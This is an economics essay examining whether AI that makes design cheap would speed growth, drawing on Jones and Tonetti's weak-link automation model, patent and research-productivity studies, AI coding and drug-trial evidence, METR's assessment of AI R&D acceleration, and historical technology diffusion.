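There are no official statistics on how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI research tool based on a language model. They used it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector, such as engine assembly in car making, and to estimate what fraction of each task was automated in various years. For private business, the estimates averaged about a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to find its margin of error. In their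 January draft, they described it as the key "weak link" in their results.

With these numbers they estimate how much TFP would have grown if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at those they already did. TFP growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, because machines would have improved only at tasks that were already cheap. The loss is smaller in most individual sectors, partly because the data for four of the five start only in 1987. It is at least 57 percent in motor vehicles, 50 percent in retail and in software, 20 percent in computers, and 28 percent in agriculture, where the calculation again starts in 1950.

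The 87 percent figure depends heavily on σ and on the language model's answers:

| Assumption | Machines' lead, points a year (at least) | Share of TFP growth lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | not given |

A loss above 100 percent means TFP would have fallen. If automation was only half as fast as the language model estimated, the calculation no longer shows that machines improved much faster than people. Since these are minimum figures, automation could still have mattered a lot, but the method could not show that it did.

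If the estimate is roughly right, most past growth came from using machines for more tasks, and making machines better at the tasks they already did would have achieved little alone. Cheap design would then matter mainly where it helped machines take over work that people still do.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate this spread from 2020 onwards. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. Machines then take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. But new ideas get harder to find. When the stock of ideas doubles, a given research budget produces only a quarter as many new ones. A research budget ten times as large therefore yields only about twice as many ideas in the long run.

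One version of the simulation assumes that the historical pattern in private business continues, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in output per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Output per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth.

The other version assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead is 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, already well above the recent US rate, then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect an outcome in between.

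Long-run growth differs greatly across three scenarios for automation. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth may explode or settle at a steady rate. When the simulation continues the history of private business, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so decades of data might not show which path the economy is on.

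Permanent weak links would still allow a large rise in income before growth slowed. In the March calibration, people still do 19 percent of tasks and earn 58 percent of income. If machines became infinitely productive at all but 5 percent of tasks, and everyone moved to the remaining 5 percent, output per person would rise about 8.5 times.

In the case where the human share never quite reaches zero, the outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly automation feeds back into more ideas and more automation. It is roughly

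Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + x/(1−σ)) / initial growth of total output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and the population is not shrinking. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. Φ is 0.95 in the case that continues the past and 2.06 in the case that follows the computer industry. With population growth of 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get close to that rate. A Φ of 0.90 implies 9 percent. By the rough formula, growth based on the private-business history changes from steady to explosive at a σ of about 0.32, very close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

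The near-term results have been more stable than this suggests. Coey's figure of 4 percent more output by 2040 comes from the January draft, which put the gain in 2060 at 19 percent. The March figures are 3 and 13 percent, and Jones's slides from May give 4 and 15. The fast scenario changed more, with projected growth in 2040 rising from almost 10 percent in March to 13 percent in May. Jones and Tonetti released another version as a working paper in November.

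### Reorganising around a weak link

Estimates of σ describe firms that mostly keep their existing way of working, but a firm can sometimes redesign production so that it needs less of a scarce task. For example, the dairies that store hot water and clean at quieter hours need only half the grid connection. Firms may therefore be able to substitute more easily over a longer period than the estimates suggest.

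Jones and Tonetti's model allows for some reorganisation. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but they can do it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a tractor that steers by satellite. The list of tasks never changes, however, so nobody can redesign a process to make a task unnecessary. Jones and Tonetti tried adding new kinds of goods that require new tasks, but left these goods out because they complicated the model while giving many of the same predictions.

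The order of tasks may matter too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study workflows in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps. They find that the gain depends on both how many steps AI can do and whether those steps are next to one another. Two firms with the same tasks and cost shares could therefore benefit by very different amounts, and one might gain a lot by rearranging its work. In their model, gains also do not always rise steadily as AI improves.

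Radiology shows that a job can be hard to automate even when AI becomes good at the job's best-known task. Jones notes that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called for an end to training new radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to everything they do besides reading scans. A hospital could perhaps assign those other duties differently, but it would still need someone to do them.

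Reorganisation would overturn the basic result only if it made substitution much easier. With a 10 percent share for design, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5, which is within the range of the estimates, lifts the gain from free design from 5 to 11 percent. A gain of a third or more would require a σ well above the estimates.

### What cost shares leave out

Software's share of costs depends on which work statisticians count as software. The 2 percent figure is close to the GDP share of the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not the programmers at a bank or a carmaker. If all software work came to 4 percent of costs, then at a σ of 0.3, making software free would raise output by 1.8 percent rather than 0.9 percent, which is still a small gain.

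Cost shares also leave out products that don't exist because designing them costs too much. A bakery with three employees doesn't commission its own planning software, and no drug company develops a medicine for a handful of patients if it cannot recover the cost. Free design might make many such products worthwhile, although a company would still have to make and test the medicine. The formula misses the value of these new products because it counts only increases in the tasks that firms already pay for.

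Past shares are a better guide to slow change than to a sudden break. The data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector. Coey argues that the past few years of AI progress should change the model's basic parameters, including how hard new ideas are to find. AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose more promising experiments. In Jones's reading of history, electricity, engines and semiconductors left US growth at about 2 percent a year, but growth might have slowed without them. AI could likewise be important even if it only keeps growth at its current rate.

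### Design improves the other tasks

The formula's biggest weakness for judging cheap design is that it holds the productivity of other tasks fixed, although design raises it. The formula treats design like cleaning or packing, a service that firms use up in making this year's output, but a better heat pump design keeps saving energy in thousands of dairies for decades.

This indirect effect could easily be larger than the direct one. If free design adds 4.6 percent to output directly and also lets every other task improve by an extra 1 percent a year, the indirect gain after 20 years is 22 percent, almost five times the direct one. But the improvements have to reach the weak links. If they reach only tasks that account for half the cost of all the other tasks, and σ is 0.3, the indirect gain after 20 years is about 9 percent, and it can never exceed 35 percent however long the improvements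 continue. People also have to build and install the new designs before any of these gains arrive.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, ideas do raise the productivity of other tasks, and growth still speeds up slowly. But research there uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so the simulation cannot represent the case that matters here, in which AI makes design cheap while construction stays expensive. The static formula can represent cheap design, but it omits the lasting effects that the simulation includes.

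Coey makes the related criticism that new ideas in the model improve every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. Weak links earn high returns, as Jones also notes, so a company that automated one could make a great deal of money. But companies had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, and the measured pace of automation already includes their efforts. Directed research would speed up growth only if AI made it much more effective than before. The result would roughly resemble the version of the model based on the computer industry, in which machines take over about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7 percent.

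Coey also points out that the model cannot represent AI that improves itself, because it lumps ideas about AI together with all other ideas. Faster progress in AI would more quickly lower the cost of the tasks AI can do, but with σ at 0.3 this would add little once those tasks were already cheap. To add much more, self-improvement would have to extend the list of tasks AI can do.

Two of Coey's proposed changes directly concern the tasks that remain. The first is to count AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human workforce. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can already replace a person completely in a given task, so digital workers would change the results mainly by multiplying faster than ordinary equipment or by doing tasks that it cannot. The second is to let machines make people better at tasks that still need people. For example, an electrician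 with an AI assistant may find a fault in half the time but still do the rewiring by hand. If some tasks always need people, long-run growth equals the rate at which people improve at them. If AI raised that rate from 0.5 to 3 percent a year, long-run growth would be six times as fast, even though machines never took over those tasks.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to improve slowly because, without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than one in 1950. This comparison fits their model, which counts work done on a computer as work by machines, but it is less convincing for tasks that a person and an AI system do together. Coey has not built the alternative model, and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model".

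Design also has weak links. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but Jones observes that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If choosing the problem or testing the prototype stays slow, AI may make calculations and drawings almost free without making finished designs much cheaper.

### How long people remain the weak link

Bayesian Investor accepts much of this reasoning but disagrees about how long tasks that need people will limit growth. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they think people will probably keep doing for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. This forecast depends on general-purpose robots, which Bayesian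 Investor expects around the end of the decade. It argues that AI can now learn skills that carry over between tasks, so robots mainly need more computing power, more data and fairly ordinary hardware engineering.

Jones and Tonetti's own model would produce explosive growth if machines could do everything, so the two sides disagree mainly about timing. Jones uses self-driving cars as an example of how long the last difficulties can take to solve. More than 20 years have passed since a well-known 2005 race for driverless vehicles. But self-driving cars had to be safe among other drivers on public roads from the start. A robot in a warehouse or a new factory has an easier task, and its owner can rebuild the workplace to suit it. We therefore can't infer much from this one slow example about how quickly robots could take over the tasks that matter most for output.

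Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This is true only if machines can rapidly expand everything else that production needs. If electricity became the scarce input and σ were low, more robots and better designs would again add little until there was more power. Bayesian Investor expects limits of this kind, including energy, after 2030. Unlike the human workforce, the power supply can grow as fast as people and machines can build and connect it, so growth would then depend on the speed of construction.

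## Is design the scarce step? Evidence from firms, software and medicine

The US has put far more people and money into research since the 1930s, but its productivity has not grown any faster. Economists offer two main explanations. One is that each researcher now achieves less because the easier discoveries came first. The other is that researchers produce ideas as readily as ever, but something later in the process keeps those ideas from raising output. AI that can do research would directly ease the first problem but might do little about the second.

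### Eighteen times the research for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known case for the first explanation. They start by splitting growth into two parts:

growth = research productivity × effective number of researchers

They calculate research productivity by dividing growth by research effort. They measure research effort as R&D spending divided by the pay of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

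Bloom and colleagues' clearest example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity in chips fell by almost 7 percent a year. It fell by around 5 percent a year in research on crop yields and on deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall reflects the extra research, since TFP growth fell by less than half.

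More research can still achieve a lot when ideas are getting harder to find. Chips became about three million times denser between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling raised the research needed for the next one by only about 14 percent. Suppose AI multiplied chip research by ten and the amount then stayed constant. Density would at first double every ten weeks, and the pace would take about 13 years, or 17 doublings, to fall back to one doubling every two years.

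In the economy as a whole, ideas seem to get harder to find much faster. If they do so at the rate that Jones and Tonetti assume, a tenfold rise in research would lift TFP growth from 1 percent a year to 10 percent at first, but it would fall to 4 percent after five years, 2.5 percent after ten and back to 1 percent after 30. TFP would then be 2.15 times its starting level, compared with 1.35 times with steady growth of 1 percent a year. This calculation generously assumes that every idea is used immediately and that ten times the research initially produces ten times the ideas.

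The method can mistake slow adoption for a shortage of new ideas, because Bloom and colleagues define an idea by its effect, as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage. They concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of seed companies that keep breeding better varieties that farmers do not buy, perhaps because a new seed is risky. Yields would stagnate, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the stagnation to the breeders.

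### Counting patents instead

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate the two explanations by measuring ideas directly. They matched US patents to confidential Census Bureau records covering nearly all private non-farm firms from 1977 to 2021. This let them test separately whether research still leads to patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

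Research still leads to patents. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by 2012–16. Within a given firm, 10 percent more R&D was associated with about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6 percent more in the 2010s. If the 2010s relationship held for much larger increases, a firm that doubled its R&D would get about 39 percent more patents, and a firm that increased it tenfold would get three times as many.

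Fort and colleagues disagree with Bloom and colleagues partly because they study different firms. Bloom's team used publicly traded companies for its firm-level evidence, and Fort's team also finds that patents per R&D dollar fell in that group. Fort's team finds that the ratio rose only when it includes private firms. The share of patents held by publicly traded firms has shrunk, and so has manufacturers' share.

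Some results do not support the claim that ideas are as easy to find as before. Fort and colleagues ran 18 versions of a test for whether firms patent less over time for a given amount of research effort. Only two versions show a clear long-term decline, but one of them uses ordinary patents and R&D spending, the most direct measures of ideas and research effort.

Patenting is also still associated with growth. In 1977–82, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points more at a firm whose patent stock grew 10 points more than another's. In 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points, or roughly 0.7 points a year. This doesn't show that patenting causes growth, since some firms may patent more because they are already growing.

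### What patents miss

Patent offices require inventions to be new and not obvious, so patents record one kind of design work fairly consistently. They miss inventions that firms keep secret, and they rarely cover better ways of organising work. Because patents also vary enormously in value, Fort and colleagues repeated their tests with citations from other firms and with "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures rose relative to R&D spending over the whole period, although breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom and then fell sharply.

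The data on patent grants end in 2016, before AI could write a plausible patent application. If AI makes drafting nearly free, the number of patents may rise without any increase in useful inventions, which would make patent counts a worse measure of ideas.

The two studies also count ideas in different units, so both could be right. A firm with 100 patents needs ten more to enlarge its stock by 10 percent, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100 more. So even if each patent costs no more to produce than before, research may have to keep expanding for growth to stay steady, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues mean by ideas getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues accept that more patents do not guarantee a faster-growing stock, but reply that the total US patent stock has grown faster over the period, with large swings.

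### The slowdown that patents do not explain

If research still yields patents and patents are still associated with growth, something else must have slowed firms down. Fort and colleagues divided the sales growth of patenting firms into the part predicted by their patents, the part predicted by changes in their workforce, and a remainder that includes the effects of firm age, firm size and anything that affected all the firms at once.

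| Period | Growth in sales over five years | Predicted by patents | Predicted by employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4 points | 7 points | 4 points |
| 2002–07 | 10% | 3 points | −1 point | 8 points |
| 2007–12 | −6% | 2 points | −5 points | −3 points |
| 2012–17 | 6% | 2 points | 5 points | −1 point |

Patents predict some growth in every period, and just over a quarter of total growth from 1977 to 2017. The "everything else" column turns negative after 2007. The financial crisis must account for some of this, but the column was still slightly negative in 2012–17.

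Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out, but they do not test this. They also count only sales by firms' US establishments, so they miss some of the return when a company designs a product in America and makes it abroad.

EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds slower workforce growth, which reduces the number of start-ups, and regulation that protects established firms. EIG, the Economic Innovation Group, is an American policy organisation where Goldschlag works. Asterisk cites research by Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity inside the average US firm kept growing at its old rate while less productive firms gained market share. If so, good ideas still help the firms that have them, but those firms no longer expand enough to lift the whole economy.

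### What this implies for a flood of AI-made ideas

If Bloom and colleagues are right, research is a binding constraint, and AI that multiplied research would raise growth, though with rapidly diminishing returns outside fields like chips. EIG concludes from Fort and colleagues' work that even millions of artificial geniuses might not bring a productivity boom. Their ideas would still have to spread, and ideas may spread less well than they used to.

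That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Firms that added patents faster did grow faster, even in the 2010s, and a drag on all firms can lower growth without making new ideas less valuable. The harder problem is that a firm's gain can differ from the economy's. The national gain is smaller than the firm-level figures if some of the extra sales come at competitors' expense, and larger if other firms copy and build on the idea. Neither study establishes which effect is stronger, and both use data from a time when research was expensive. Software offers a more direct test, because AI has already made one kind of design work very cheap.

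### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The first generation of tools suggests the next few lines of code, the second writes and edits code alongside the developer, and the third completes whole tasks alone.

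The gains shrink at each stage between writing code and publishing a finished program. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three generations.

| What developers produce | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
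| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a weak-link model in which people still have to review changes, combine them and decide what to release. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. That is slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, and comes from the kind of work where AI has advanced furthest.

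Counting releases probably understates the gain, since some releases contain many more features than others, while counting lines of code surely overstates it, because AI tools can produce needlessly long code. Commits or pull requests may be a closer measure of useful work, but a developer can split the same work into more of them. The real increase in finished software could therefore be well above 30 percent and still far below the increase in code.

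Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the additional software, by tracking new programs in Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps attract almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. People also have limited hours to spend on apps, so a better supply could make them happier without increasing total use.

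These markets exclude the software companies write for themselves, which may be where cheap code helps most. Unlike a new app, which has to compete for attention, a program that schedules a factory's deliveries only needs to work for that factory.

### How one company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies such a setting at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools. The paper analyses the work of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

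The company met its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 changes in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The changes also became larger, and at most a fifth of the gain came from developers working more days. Not all of the rise came from AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of co-workers in the same months, they estimated that AI raised it by 46 percent. They consider this an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, because this company was unusually keen on AI.

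Human reviewers could not keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of changes on which they left a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

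Careful human review thus behaved much like the capacity limits described earlier. Multiplying these shares by the number of changes implies that reviews with written comments grew only about 1.7-fold, not much faster than the number of reviewers grew. If every change had still needed the same human attention, the company could not have come close to tripling its output. It got around the limit by having machines check more of the work and people approve more of it without comment.

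Whether that was a real improvement depends on the quality of the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is encouraging, but some faults take years to appear. He and colleagues did not measure how much the extra changes were worth to customers. They found that AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the only reason for the difference, but the result suggests that code written with AI is hardest to use where it has to fit an existing system.

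Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that human review is a lasting bottleneck, but this company removed much of it in less than a year. Software companies can do this because the checking is also done on a computer, whereas a drug company has to give a drug to people and wait to find out whether it is safe.

### Drug development after instant discovery

A new drug starts as a molecule that acts on a target in the body, usually a protein. Chemists improve the molecule, and researchers test it in cells and animals, then in people. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety in a small group, phase 2 trials look for the first good evidence that the drug works, and phase 3 trials test it in many more patients. All of this counts as design work, so we can use medicine to study what happens when AI speeds up one part of design while another part stays slow.

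The figures for the first two stages below come from *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010), which used industry benchmarks and data from the drug company Eli Lilly. The others come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, published in 2021 by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group.

| Stage | Average years | Share of drugs that move on |
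|---|---|---|
| Discovery, from target to finished molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Preclinical tests | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 91% |

The stages add up to 16 years. If AI made discovery instant, a drug would still take 11.5 years, 28 percent less. If preclinical tests were instant too, it would take 10.5 years. As with the factories that took three years to design, patients would get each drug sooner. But the number of new drugs approved each year would not permanently rise unless companies also ran more trials or had more success in them.

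Only 7.9 percent of drugs that enter phase 1 eventually win approval, so companies must test about 13 drugs in trials for each approval. Ten times as many candidates would need ten times as many trials, with the patients, doctors and money to run them. Choosing better candidates would help much more. If AI raised the phase 2 success rate from 29 to 40 percent and changed nothing else, the same number of candidates entering trials would yield 38 percent more approvals.

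Early results give some reason to hope for this. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted the drugs that AI-focused companies had taken through trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate, but success in phase 1 mostly means that a drug is safe enough to continue. Four of the ten that completed phase 2 succeeded. With so few drugs, the true phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, so the result does not show that AI picks drugs that work better.

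Individual drugs have had mixed results since then. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, and took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for preclinical tests. Xu and colleagues reported a phase 2 trial with 71 patients in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Patients on 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short. Recursion, another company that relies on AI, dropped REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, in May 2025 after longer-term data did not confirm early signs of benefit.

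Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has gone further. The biotechnology company Nimbus developed it with Schrödinger, whose software combines physical simulation with machine learning. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that the pill had succeeded in phase 3 trials. People disagree about whether to call it "AI-designed", since much of the work relied on chemists and conventional simulation. It went through the same sequence of trials as any other drug.

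Better AI might eventually shorten clinical trials too, for example by identifying the patients most likely to respond, so that fewer patients are needed for a clear result. But a trial that follows patients for a year takes at least a year, however good the drug is.

### AI research as a counter-example

AI companies can test a new model in hours or days by giving it problems with known answers. A better model can also help with the research that produces the next one. If design is the scarce step anywhere, it should be in AI, and faster research should quickly lead to better products.

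The best evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

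That estimate relies on an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate its recent speed-up.

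METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this a very uncertain judgement. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors.

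Some people expect the acceleration to compound. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also takes the lack of visible bottlenecks as a sign that AI may soon improve itself with little human help. Both acknowledge that the estimates could be wrong. One year of data can show that progress has sped up, but it is weak evidence of whether each further improvement will bring the next one sooner.

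Even here, large gains in code output seem to produce smaller gains in results. Anthropic says that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024, and that its models are improving about twice as fast as before. The two comparisons use different starting periods, and a line of code may be worth less than it used to be, so the ratio is only suggestive. The pattern resembles the one Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub. But doubling the pace of progress raises growth in capability for as long as the new pace lasts, whereas a 30 percent increase in releases is a one-time gain.

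Better models also reach customers quickly. They run in data centres that already exist, and a customer can often switch to a new model by changing a setting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent by April 2026. It rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer over the nine months to April 2026.

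Output did not clearly rise more for AI users than for non-users after any of three model releases. However, only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, too few for a precise comparison. Output rose mainly with how much each developer had already used the tools. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, even though all had access to the same models.

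## How long past technologies took to spread

The date when a technology becomes available can be a poor guide to when it affects output, as the light users at that software company show. Historical studies therefore measure the adoption lag (which here ends when a technology first arrives in a country), the share of potential users who have taken it up at all, and the intensity of use.

The spread of the American tractor looks very different when measured by share of farms than by share of pulling power. In 1940 only 23 percent of American farms had a tractor, but Olmstead and Rhode (2001) calculate in *Reshaping the Landscape* that tractors already supplied 65 percent of the pulling power on farms, with draught animals supplying the rest.

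### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

The standard picture of adoption comes from Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, a study of how American farmers switched to a new kind of seed. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines of the plant. In almost every area, the share of corn land planted with it followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the end. Griliches described each area with a logistic function:

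share at time t = K/(1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

K is the ceiling, the share that the area eventually reaches. The slope b measures how fast the technology spreads, and a sets the starting date. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 2 ln(9)/b years, which is 4.4 years if b is 1 and 8.8 if b is 0.5.

Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while some areas of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, points out that breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and that good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the areas with the most corn to plant. Much of the South's delay therefore came from the wait for suitable hybrids rather than from farmers being slow to adopt them.

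Once farmers could buy suitable hybrid corn seed, profit largely determined how fast they switched to it. Griliches estimated that hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20 percent almost everywhere, which meant more extra bushels on good land than on poor land. Farmers in the Corn Belt switched fastest and ended up planting nearly all their corn with hybrids. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at about 30 to 60 percent of corn land because they were not profitable on the worst fields. Even in Iowa, almost no farmers planted their whole crop with hybrid seed the first time they tried it.

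Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes part of this story. Hybrids beat older varieties in nearly all of Iowa's field trials, but Sutch argues that in 1936 they had no clear economic advantage. He says the first adopters responded to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose secretary had founded the leading hybrid seed company. Later adopters had seen a hybrid survive the droughts of 1934 and 1936. Over the next half-century, the yields of newly released hybrids also rose by more than a bushel an acre a year.

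The shape of an adoption curve is not enough to show what produced it. An S-shape appears if people copy their neighbours, much as an infection spreads. It also appears if users differ in how much they would gain and the product gradually gets better or cheaper. Better information would speed up adoption in the first case but might do little in the second.

Hybrid corn spread unusually fast. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, calculate from Griliches's estimates that it took 4 to 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, depending on the area. They also cite Grübler's study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years. Steam locomotives took 54 years. A farmer could try hybrid corn on one field for one season, whereas a railway had to buy a locomotive.

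### Counting how much people use

A logistic curve suits a share, which cannot exceed 100 percent, but the total amount of use has no such limit. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* splits that total into three factors:

output from a technology = share of workers using it × their relative productivity × total output

Relative productivity here means output per worker among those with the technology divided by output per worker in the whole economy. The share of workers may follow an S-shaped curve, but the other two factors can keep rising after that share levels off. Once every office has a telephone, for example, people can still install more lines and make more calls.

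Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, examined about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. They found that once the data include how intensively technologies are used, their spread does not follow a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling. A logistic forecast fitted to total use could therefore predict a ceiling that does not exist.

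### Reading an arrival date from a curve

Few countries recorded when they first used each technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the shape of the usage curve. Leaving out an adjustment for wages, their equation is

log of use = country's level + log of national income + steady trend + c × ln(t − T)

where T is the year the technology arrived and c is a positive number that is the same in every country. The last term rises quickly at first and then flattens. It grows by 0.69c between the first and second years after arrival, but by only 0.02c between the fiftieth and the fifty-first. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology must have arrived recently. If the curve is nearly straight, it arrived long ago. The height of the curve, after allowing for income and the arrival date, shows how intensively the country uses the technology.

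The method dates the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria, which is 25, 80, 113 and 171 years after the first American steamboat patent in 1788. The published version, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), reports an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. It attributes at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in when technologies arrived.

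The 45-year average covers many poor countries, so it overstates the wait in a rich one. It also counts only the time until use begins, which may be decades before most people have the technology. The method often fails as well. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, 394 of 1,278 estimated adoption dates were more than ten years before the technology's invention. This can happen when the data are noisy, when a war or decolonisation disrupted normal use, or when the records begin after the curve has already straightened.

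### Earlier arrival, wider gaps in use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) applied a similar method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest of the world. With each later year of invention, the lag shrank by about 0.8 percent in the Western group and 1.1 percent elsewhere, so poor countries were catching up in how soon they got new technology.

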